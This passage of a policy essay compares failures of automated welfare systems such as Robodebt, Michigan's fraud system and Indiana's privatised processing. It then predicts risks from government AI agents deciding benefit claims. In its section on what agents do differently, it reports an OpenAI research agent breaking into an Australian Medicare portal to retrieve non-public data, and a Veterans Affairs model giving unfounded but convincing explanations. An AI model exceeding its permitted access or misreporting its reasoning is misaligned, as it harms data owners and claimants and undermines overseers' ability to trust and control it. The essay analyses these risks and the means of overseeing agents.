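| UK asylum summaries, from 2024 | Backlog, hotel costs | Language model | What went into a summary | Yes; time spent on transcripts unknown | Claimant | About a year for faulty summaries; wrong decisions unknown | Nothing so far |
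| Nebraska Medicaid, 2026 | Early start, no extra staff | Fixed rules, data matching | Who needn't send proof | For people who reply; otherwise unknown | The state's records first, then the enrollee | Wrongful losses unknown | Nothing so far |

California is the only case that began with a sudden flood of claims. In most of the others, politicians or managers created much of the pressure by choosing a savings target, a deadline or a smaller staff, so they could also have relieved it.

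### Five failures, tested case by case

Five failures recur in accounts of these systems. Officials spend less time on each case, the person affected has to prove the facts, and managers count output but not errors. Appeals come too late and fix one case at a time, and managers who depend on the savings resist warnings.

| | Less review time | Burden of proof moves | Output counted, errors not | Appeals late, one at a time | Managers resist warnings |
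|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australian cancellations | Unknown | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| California | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Veterans Affairs | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK asylum | Partly | No | Partly | Too early | No sign |
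| Nebraska | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Too early | Unknown |

The Netherlands doesn't fit the first column, because officials there gave the selected families more attention than other applicants. The harm came from the rule they applied to whatever they found. Losing review time matters if the review was catching mistakes. In California, the earlier manual checks had found one fraudulent claim in every 500, so dropping them did little harm.

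In the UK, asylum seekers have always had to make their own case, so the burden of proof didn't shift. In Nebraska, Congress put the burden on enrollees, and data matching removes it for about three-quarters of them.

Uncounted errors are the most widespread of the five failures, and every case is rated at least "partly" for them. The Home Office comes closest to an exception because it has counted the faulty summaries in a sample.

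Carney calculated that only one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the external tribunal, or roughly 400 of 794,000. He assumes every debt was wrong, which is probably an overcount, but even if only half were wrong, only about one in 1,000 of those reached the tribunal. Dutch families did reach the courts, but for years judges approved what the tax office was doing. California corrected hundreds of thousands of flags within months through identity checks, which were much faster than appeals.

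Governments sometimes resist warnings for reasons other than a need for savings. Australia's employment department took ten months to pause the unlawful cancellations after it recognised the problem, though no savings target seems to have depended on them. Michigan had more at stake, and in 2016 its governor's office said state law prevented it from reviewing fraud cases more than a year old. According to Michigan Public, Congressman Sander Levin replied that the U.S. Department of Labor had said this limit didn't apply to cases the state had handled in breach of federal rules. In the Netherlands, by contrast, senior tax officials themselves proposed softening the rule, but another ministry refused.

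### The same policy, processed by hand

Perhaps bad policy caused the harm and automation only increased it. Averaging incomes was unlawful whether a computer or a clerk did it. Fewer than one in ten recipients had a stable income, according to government data cited in Carney's *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026), so an officer averaging by hand would also have produced wrong debts. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule was ruining families years before the risk model existed.

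But the increase in the number of cases can account for most of the harm. Australia carried out about 1.15 million Robodebt reviews between 2015 and 2019. At the earlier pace of 20,000 a year, officers would have completed 100,000 in five years. Even if they had averaged everyone's income and been wrong just as often, more than 90% of the wrong debts would not have existed. The government could have hired more officers, but that would have used up much of the saving.

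Indiana is a better test because the same benefit rules applied there under two ways of working. In 2006 the state awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications and renewals. From October 2007, 59 of the 92 counties moved to a system of websites and call centres, while the other 33 kept their local caseworkers. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees transferred to IBM. Families in the 59 counties no longer had their own caseworker. Instead, whichever worker was free took the next task from a computerised queue.

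Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used records of nearly 3 million people to estimate the effect. In its simplest form, their method is:

effect = change in enrolment in IBM counties − change in enrolment in other counties

This comparison assumes that enrolment in the two groups would have moved together without the change. SNAP enrolment had moved together for 18 years, if the two most populous counties are left out. A year after the change, enrolment was down 15% in SNAP, 24% in cash assistance for families and 4% in Medicaid.

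The three programmes differed largely because of their renewal procedures. Families on cash assistance had to renew every six months and report every change in income, whereas people on Medicaid typically renewed once a year. From January 2027, adults subject to the Medicaid work requirement will also have to renew every six months, so Indiana's 4% may understate what a similar breakdown would do now.

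The number of unprocessed documents in Indiana rose from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Some call-centre workers recommended refusing applications prematurely so that their work would look timely. The state stopped expanding the system in January 2009 and ended the contract that December. Four years after the system closed, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the counties that had used it.

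People who dropped out at renewal tended to be poorer and were more often disabled, while those who failed to get in when they applied tended to be less needy. Wu and Meyer measured enrolment, so the study can't show how many of the people who lost benefits still qualified. It also can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of the call centres and the loss of caseworkers, though the three often come together when an agency buys a system.

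Manual processing does not guarantee fair treatment either. Eubanks (2013), in *Caseworkers vs. Computers*, acknowledges that automated systems can spare people a caseworker's judgement, the stigma of asking for help and routine invasions of privacy. In Michigan, staff took part in many of the fraud findings that failed on review.

### Hostility and dishonesty

Graycar and Masters (2021) argue in *A failure of artificial intelligence* that Robodebt's bureaucratic process was "malign" and meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise people on welfare. In *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, Shah blames a political culture that made scapegoats of welfare recipients. A minister's televised promise to track people down supports this view, although it doesn't prove that he knew the debts were wrong.

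The evidence of dishonesty is firmer. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Royal Commission found the proposal Cabinet received was misleading. An honest proposal might have prevented the scheme.

Another Australian error shows that these failures don't require hostility or dishonesty. From 2004 to 2020, Centrelink misallocated earnings when a person's pay period overlapped two benefit periods. It often didn't know on which days the person had earned the money, so it relied on assumptions. This caused at least 100,000 unintended errors, which were usually small and could go in either direction. They went undetected for years.

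California's officials had spent much of 2020 trying to get money to people. They froze accounts because they feared fraud and could act on that fear quickly.

Officials approved Robodebt and defended it for so long partly because of hostility and dishonesty, and automation let them apply it to so many people. The remedies differ too. A lawful income test would have prevented most of Robodebt's wrong debts. California needed to notify people before stopping their payments, and a more accurate fraud score would only have reduced the number of people cut off without notice.

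### The systems nobody investigates

All eight cases drew attention from journalists, auditors, lawyers or researchers, and problems draw more attention than routine success. Suppose governments run 100 automated systems and ten fail badly. If investigators report on 80% of the failures and 2% of the successes, their reports will cover eight failures and about two successes. Someone who reads all the reports will think that 80% of the systems fail, when the true figure is 10%.

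McDonald's *Robodebt is just one reason why we should be worried about AI* mentions one success, the Australian tax office, which gathers much of people's income data and assesses their returns automatically. Most people notice only the refund. The same office supplied Robodebt's income figures, but these were annual, so they suited a yearly tax bill much better than a fortnightly benefit.

Routine audits are less biased towards scandal. GAO's *Food Stamp Automation*, an older review of several locations, found that the locations hadn't achieved all the benefits they expected. North Dakota expected its new system to save staff time, but it didn't change how long they spent processing cases. Disappointments like this may be common, but they rarely lead to a public inquiry.

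The selection of cases also weakens the list of five failures. Carney says most new Australian welfare proposals come from Cabinet's demands for savings, so successful schemes probably had savings targets too. Researchers would need to compare similar schemes with and without such targets to find out whether the targets make failure more likely. Nobody appears to have done this for automated benefits.

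The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because some failures are never discovered. For most of the 16 years that Centrelink misallocated earnings, the practice would have counted as a success.

### Renewals without a form

Automatic renewal is probably the best candidate for automation that works under pressure. The state asks for paperwork only if the records it already has don't show whether a person still qualifies, as in the first step of Nebraska's process.

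After the pandemic, states had to recheck everyone on Medicaid, and they used federal waivers to make renewals easier. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) gives the share of renewals unfinished at the end of the month they were due. The median state had 18% unfinished in the third quarter of 2023 and 4.3% in the second quarter of 2025. By early 2026 the median had risen to 7.0%, and North Dakota's share was 24.8%.

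The fall after 2023 is encouraging, but automatic renewal may not have caused it, because the rush of post-pandemic checks also ended. The same period included the software failures and procedural losses of 2023. Automatic renewal helps people whose records are complete and current, and leaves staff with the cases that are hardest to document.

Some advocates want to extend the approach to people who have never applied. The Roosevelt Institute's *Public Digital Infrastructure for a Safety Net That Delivers*, published in November 2026, estimates that more than $227 billion in benefits authorised by Congress goes undelivered each year. It proposes more automatic enrolment and simpler checks under existing law.

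### Software may approve, only people may refuse

Automatic renewal suggests a broader rule that software may approve cases but only officials may refuse them, so the software must pass any case it can't approve to an official. North Carolina's automatic unemployment payments already work this way, and Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy recommend automatic approvals for Medicaid. Under this rule, Michigan's computer could not have issued a fraud finding, and Robodebt's could not have issued a debt.

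The cost is more improper payments. Suppose software approves 75,000 renewals, and 1% of these go to ineligible people whom an official would have caught. If each mistake costs $3,000 before the next renewal, then:

extra improper payments = 75,000 × 1% × $3,000 = $2.25 million

staff cost saved = 75,000 × half an hour × $50 an hour = $1.875 million

The agency loses $375,000. But if officials would have wrongly dropped 2% of these people over paperwork, the software keeps 1,500 of them covered at a net cost of $250 each, on top of the benefits they were due anyway. Many people would consider that worthwhile. These figures are invented, and a real agency would have to measure both error rates before deciding.

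The calculation would be much less favourable to automatic approval for new claims during a wave of organised fraud like that of 2020. An agency renewing benefits usually knows whom it is paying, so automatic approval is safer for renewals. For new claims, the agency could require an identity check, hold back large backdated payments and have staff examine a random sample of approvals.

Federal penalties may push states the other way. Michigan has begun using an AI tool that helps staff review SNAP cases line by line before payment, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The tool could also catch underpayments, but the penalties give the state no similar reason to look for wrongful refusals.

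The rule also doesn't ensure that the official who refuses a case has read it. After the MiDAS scandal, Michigan passed a law against fraud findings without human verification, according to the AI Incident Database. The state had already said in 2016 that a person was reviewing every automatic fraud flag, but John Philo of the Sugar Law Center maintained that the state was still deciding cases automatically. Some decisions also need judgement from the start. CDT's *Humans in the Loop* (2025) advises agencies to consider first whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. A fixed rule was not appropriate for the Australian cancellations, because the law required officials to consider a person's circumstances.

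Agencies must also decide what happens to cases that nobody reaches in time. A California lawsuit summarised by Leagle concerned a system that automatically cut or ended a family's welfare when a required report was late. A caseworker could prevent this by entering the information once it arrived, so families lost money when caseworkers were behind.

An Illinois case from the early 1980s, *Smith v. Miller*, led to the opposite default. The state had failed to decide requests for special medical services within the time limits, so a court ordered it to approve automatically any request it did not decide in time. An appeals court upheld the order. Under this default, a backlog costs the state money, which gives it a reason to hire staff. But staff also have a reason to refuse cases just before the deadline, as Indiana's call-centre workers did to look timely. An agency that adopts the Illinois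 default should therefore recheck a random sample of refusals.

### Carney's doubts about prevention

Terry Carney thinks prevention deserves the most attention, because automated schemes can harm so many people so quickly. He also thinks the usual preventive measures won't work for mass decisions about welfare.

Carney argues that a government expecting large savings will not publicise its plan before the budget. By the time it consults anyone, it has announced the scheme and counted the savings. Officials may then invite future users to help design the system, but he thinks this usually becomes token approval of a decision already made. Taking part would protect users only if they could decide whether to automate at all and could change the system later.

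He thinks public hearings before an independent body, like those for planning permission, would probably be adequate. But governments have never seriously considered them, partly because of the cost and delay. He also objects to reserving strict safeguards for systems that look risky. Centrelink usually misallocated small sums of earnings each fortnight, so an assessor might have rated the system low-risk, even though the errors built up over years.

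Carney recommends that governments launch such schemes as trials and accept that the savings may shrink. He also wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. Robodebt had a trial, but the department went ahead despite the poor response, which shows why those powers matter.

The weak point in Carney's proposal is that the same government would have to create and fund the regulator. A government that won't hold a public hearing has little reason to set up a body that could stop its savings plan, and Carney acknowledges that Australia has made no serious progress on one. A milder reform has had mixed early results. Australia's new tribunal can refer widespread problems for investigation, but when it made its first referral in December 2024, about the misallocated earnings, the Administrative Review Council declined to hold an inquiry.

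Officials suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly soon after a tribunal ruling that year. Britain's Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, had a similar problem with the timing of earnings. According to Carney, the government refused to change the system because rebuilding it would cost too much.

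## What the cases predict about governments using AI agents

By late 2026, many governments had announced or started testing AI agents, but it was hard to find a clear public example of one that could refuse a benefit or cancel a payment by itself. Predictions about such agents therefore have to rest mostly on what agencies did with simpler software.

### Announcements, pilots and working agents

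The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its cabinet said AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, said AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". An official statement in May, protocol.dubai.ae's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), described the agents' purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

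Most of what the UAE has announced since then is groundwork. The cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 employees (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026), was approved in late November (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). That month the government unveiled an assistant called mira, but people can't use it until March 2027 (Saseendran, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, 2026). Dubai has its own programme, which in October was going to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 public bodies (The National, *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing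 government services*, 2026).

US federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Nearly 60% of those with a known status were pilots or hadn't started. These figures cover every kind of AI, so they don't show how many agents are in use. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) reports that more than half of federal agencies plan to pilot agents. Fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them, and fewer than a third have a written procedure for shutting one down.

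Several US agencies with heavy workloads want AI to help. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that giving patent examiners AI agents could shorten patent review to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers that an AI system would start working within 30 days on the backlog of applications for DACA, which protects from deportation some people who came to the country as children (IANS, 2026, *US plans AI push for visa processing*). In July, Department of Veterans Affairs officials said that AI would not replace the people who process claims. Congresswoman Nikki Budzinski said that some employees had reported incorrect information from the department's tools (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

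The agents already in use mostly read, search and talk. PYMNTS reports that Virginia used them to scan regulatory documents and cut permit processing times by nearly 80%. This suggests that they helped simplify the rules rather than decide permits. A California health plan uses one to phone members about renewals. PYMNTS also counts Kansas's automatic unemployment decisions as part of the move to agents, though these don't require an agent. The UK's asylum tools only summarise and search.

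A World Economic Forum framework rates half of 70 government functions as ready for agents now, with managing appointments, validating documents and giving out public information ranked highest. Booking appointments carries little risk, but an agent validating documents can cause a procedural denial by wrongly rejecting someone's payslip.

### Old pressures and a new one

Agencies want AI agents for much the same reasons they wanted earlier software. The UAE hopes to cut operating costs and provide services faster, according to Dubai Media Office. In the United States, staff cuts have already become an argument against human review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, as saying "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas was talking about IT tools, not benefit cases, and an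 adviser at Customs and Border Protection still favoured keeping people involved. But a benefits manager with too few caseworkers could easily make the same argument.

Agents can also add to an agency's workload from outside. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, from 11 jurisdictions, of AI causing a surge in requests to government. Some German social courts, which hear benefits disputes, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Only some of the surges charted in the paper began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so AI can't explain all of them.

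If a court is working at 80% of its capacity and its cases rise by 55%, its caseload reaches 124% of capacity. If each case takes as long as before, the court falls behind by more than 12 weeks' work in a year. Schmitz and colleagues think governments will probably be able to stop most such surges. But the quickest remedies, such as fees, often keep out people who need the service. A government could also use its own agents to process the extra cases, which would shorten the queue but leave officials with even less time for each case.

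Officials can still keep software outside the strictest rules by calling it advisory. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found 110 uses that US federal agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, often because the AI's output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called this definition "extremely narrow". An agent that gathers the evidence, summarises it and recommends a refusal may have effectively decided the case before an official opens the file. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies do class as high-impact lack some of the required information about safeguards.

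### What agents do differently

An AI agent can read a faxed form, which Michigan's computer couldn't, and could also detect from a payslip that someone's wages stopped in the week she lost her job. This should prevent many of the errors that fixed rules caused. But agents also let agencies automate decisions they used to leave to people, such as whether someone is too ill to work, and mistakes in those decisions are harder to prove.

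An agent with access to several systems can spread a mistake across them. Suppose it wrongly concludes that a woman has moved in with a well-paid partner. Older software might have stopped one benefit. An agent could change her household record, stop her food aid, end her health cover and start reclaiming last year's payments, all within minutes. If she won an appeal against one of these decisions, the others might still stand. Rojas wants agents to have "minimal privileges", which would help because an agent that can only propose a change can't trigger the others that would follow from it.

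Agents also write fluent explanations, which can sound convincing even when they are unfounded, as the Veterans Affairs model's did. Brookings points out that an administrator can trace a database query step by step but may be unable to reproduce the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendation. A clear letter would be a great improvement on Michigan's vague notices, but if it contained a wrong fact, it could persuade someone entitled to a benefit that appealing is pointless.

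If many offices use the same model, they may all get the same kind of case wrong. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which Brookings had details, so a few companies could supply many agencies. A shared platform such as FedAI might have this problem too, though its agents could run on different models, and a government could correct an error everywhere at once.

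AI agents also sometimes do things nobody asked them to do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was internal to OpenAI, not a government deployment, and the prime minister said he didn't believe it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

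### Fifty thousand decisions a day

Suppose an agent decides 50,000 benefit cases a day, more than all the fraud findings Michigan's computer made on its own in almost two years. For staff to check a random 1% of those decisions, or 500 files, at 20 minutes each would take 21 people working eight hours.

The agent is usually right, but it wrongly counts foster carers' allowances as wages, so it refuses every foster carer. They make up 0.1% of cases, or 50 a day (these figures are invented).

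foster carers in the sample = 50 × 1% = 0.5 a day

Staff see one of these refusals about every two days. By the time they have seen ten, 20 days have passed and the agent has wrongly refused 1,000 people. In general, on average:

people harmed by the nth sighting = n ÷ share of cases that staff check

The size of the group doesn't appear in this formula. If there were only five foster carers a day, staff would need 200 days to see ten of them, and the agent would again have refused 1,000 by then.

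Even finding ten of these errors may not be enough to reveal their shared cause. Staff read 10,000 files in those 20 days. If the agent also makes scattered mistakes in 1% of other cases, staff will find about 100 of those too, and somebody has to notice that ten of the 110 errors have the same cause. If reviewers miss 40% of the errors in the files they read, they will find the tenth wrongly refused foster carer only after about 1,670 such refusals.

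The agency can do much better by choosing its sample carefully. The table assumes that the agent refuses 10% of all cases, or 5,000 a day.

| What staff check | Files a day | Foster carers seen a day | Days until the tenth | People harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all decisions | 500 | 0.5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 10% of all decisions | 5,000 | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| 10% of refusals only | 500 | 5 | 2 | 100 |

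The same 21 people find the problem ten times sooner if they check only refusals. But then nobody looks for improper payments, so an agency would probably want to keep some checks for approvals.

Suppose ten agencies use the same model and each decides 5,000 cases a day. If each checks a 1% sample, it will find a wrongly refused foster carer about once every 20 days. After 20 days, a typical agency has found one and may have dismissed it as an isolated mistake, although the ten agencies together have wrongly refused 1,000. They would find the pattern much sooner if they pooled the errors they found.

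Appeals wouldn't help much sooner. If a first appeal took 24 days, as in Michigan, an agent that ran every day would decide another 1.2 million cases before the first person to appeal got an answer.

### Five predictions

The cases support five predictions about agencies that let AI agents decide cases or recommend decisions. Enough evidence to test them should exist by the end of 2028.

1. Agencies that use agents to look for fraud and debts will make more wrongful adverse decisions in total, even if a smaller share of their decisions is wrong. Australia went from about 20,000 reviews a year to a planned 783,000, and Michigan's computer searched claims from years earlier. If staff wrongly billed 10% of 20,000 people, they would harm 2,000. An agent that wrongly billed only 1% of 783,000 would harm 7,830. Independent audits that found a lower total after agencies adopted agents would refute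 this.

2. Agencies facing a legal deadline or a savings target will launch agents before they finish testing them. Australia had scheduled user testing of Robodebt's screens for after the launch, and Dutch officials built their risk model over a long weekend. Nevada spent almost two years on its appeals tool, but its backlog had already shrunk, so it was in less of a hurry. The prediction is wrong if agencies under pressure postpone launches after bad test results as often as other agencies do.

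3. Agencies will report how fast their agents work long before they report how often the agents wrongly refuse people. In all eight cases agencies fell short in counting errors, and Nevada's employment department claimed faster decisions in an award entry before its tool had launched. It would take only a little honesty to prove this one false. Most agencies with such agents would have to publish a rate of wrongful refusals, based on a random sample, within a year of launch.

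4. Wrongful refusals will fall mainly on people whose lives are hard to document. Income averaging produced false debts for people with irregular work, and missing information caused 92% of Nebraska's reported losses at renewal. This is probably the prediction most likely to fail, because agents can make sense of messy evidence that older software couldn't use. It fails if audits find that people with irregular earnings are wrongly refused hardly more often than people with steady ones.

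5. Outsiders will expose most of the serious failures. Lawyers and a university clinic worked out what Michigan was doing, recipients had to take Robodebt to court, and journalists investigated the Veterans Affairs tool. Australia's employment department is a partial exception, since it paused its unlawful cancellations before the Ombudsman reported on them. If agencies' own monitoring uncovers most of the failures that become public, the prediction is wrong. This test is slightly unfair to agencies, because the public may never hear about an error that an agency quietly finds and fixes.

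New outside bodies could at least uncover failures sooner. In November 2026, New York's attorney general created a unit to investigate harm from AI and enforce the state's AI laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

### The case for agents

There is a good case that these predictions are too pessimistic. The errors at the Home Office and the Department of Veterans Affairs came from OpenAI models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Caseworkers also make many mistakes. In the Los Angeles experiment, those working without a chatbot got about half of the hard questions wrong. If an agent gets 95% of such cases right, an agency that leaves them to people will wrongly refuse more families and should have to explain why that is acceptable.

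Agents can also check every file, which few governments could afford to pay people to do. In the foster carer example, a second agent could review all 50,000 decisions and pass the 500 most doubtful to staff. Even if it picked out only a tenth of the wrongly refused foster carers, staff would see five a day, ten times as many as in a random 1% sample. It would do worse than random sampling only if it picked out fewer than 1% of them, which could happen if both agents ran on the same model and made the same mistake about allowances. The agency should use a different model for checking and also keep some random checks.

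Human review could also become faster. Suppose an agent finds the letter about the foster care allowance and shows the official the relevant line, so that a check takes five minutes instead of 20. The same 21 people could then check 2,000 files a day, and they would see the tenth foster carer after 250 refusals instead of 1,000. But an agency with a savings target might keep checking 500 files a day and employ only about five reviewers. The older cases give some reason to expect agencies to cut reviewers rather than check more files.

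Claimants can use agents as well. Schmitz and colleagues describe agents that explain complicated rules, compare someone's circumstances with the eligibility criteria and alert people to benefits they didn't know about. An agent could also draft an appeal. In Michigan, 62,784 fraud findings went unappealed. If agents had helped claimants appeal half of them, the roughly 31,000 extra cases would have overwhelmed the judges. But the agency could hardly have ignored so many appeals, so a surge in requests may sometimes help to get a faulty system corrected.

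Speed matters in itself. The US Social Security Administration decided initial disability claims 40 days faster in fiscal year 2026 than two years earlier, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), and 40 days is a long time for someone who can't work and has no income. The agency calls this a 17% improvement, which implies a fall from roughly 235 days to 195, and says its backlog shrank by 23%. It credits a "digital-first strategy", which includes much more than AI, and these figures don't measure whether its decisions were right.

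A better model wouldn't have fixed the worst rules, such as the Dutch all-or-nothing rule. It might have flagged averaging as unlawful, but government lawyers had already told Australian officials that it was.

### The danger of adopting too late

Slow adoption may be dangerous too. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought, worries mainly that the US government won't be able to cope with catastrophic threats from advanced AI. But part of her argument applies to benefits agencies as well:

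1. Governments adopt AI more slowly than companies do, because they have too few technical staff, complicated purchasing rules and old computer systems.
2. If AI improves at an accelerating rate, a government that stays the same number of years behind will fall further and further behind in what its systems can do.
3. Pressure to automate builds up until a crisis or a change of political priorities makes agencies adopt AI in a hurry.
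4. By then the systems are more capable and more dangerous to use without thorough testing, a few companies probably control them, and the agencies have neither the time nor the expertise to test them.

She concludes that gradual adoption is much safer, because agencies can build up expertise, test systems repeatedly and put safeguards in place.

Some of the cases fit this well. Kansas entered the pandemic with a computer system from the 1970s, and California brought in face recognition while more than a million people were waiting for money. Most states keep their existing Medicaid vendors because they have no time to look for better ones before January.

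Michigan and Australia failed despite years of experience with relevant software. Australia had been matching welfare and tax records for more than 20 years before Robodebt, and Michigan had used the same system for over six years when it froze 540,000 claims in 2020. An agency learns about its software's errors from experience only if somebody counts them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) says agencies should collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to the next ones, which suggests they don't reliably do so now.

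The US government has also adopted AI faster since Vaintrob wrote in April 2025. According to FedScoop, more than three-quarters of the major federal agencies covered by one financial management law said that in 2025 they had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Using a chatbot gives staff some practice with AI, but drafting emails with one is poor preparation for supervising an agent that decides claims.

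Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* discusses several downsides of adoption, including the power that suppliers could gain over government. It also warns that steady adoption could make officials want more automation than they can safely handle. A reader commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that it should say more about the downsides, such as government dependence on AI. Dependence would be a serious problem in casework. If each of the 50,000 daily cases in the example took a person half an hour, the agency would need 3,125 caseworkers to replace the agent. With only 21 reviewers left, it couldn't turn off a faulty agent without stopping most of its work.

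Vaintrob recommends preparing for both a rushed rollout and a breakdown. Governments could arrange for outside experts to join an agency at short notice, develop tests in advance, and make sure qualified staff can step in if a system fails. She points out that agencies drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they need them most, so she wants safeguards that are easy to follow and, where possible, automatic.

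Few agencies will pay thousands of caseworkers to stand by in case an AI agent fails. A cheaper precaution would be a rule that existing payments continue automatically whenever the agency switches the agent off. New applicants would still have to wait, so the agency would need enough staff to handle the most urgent cases.
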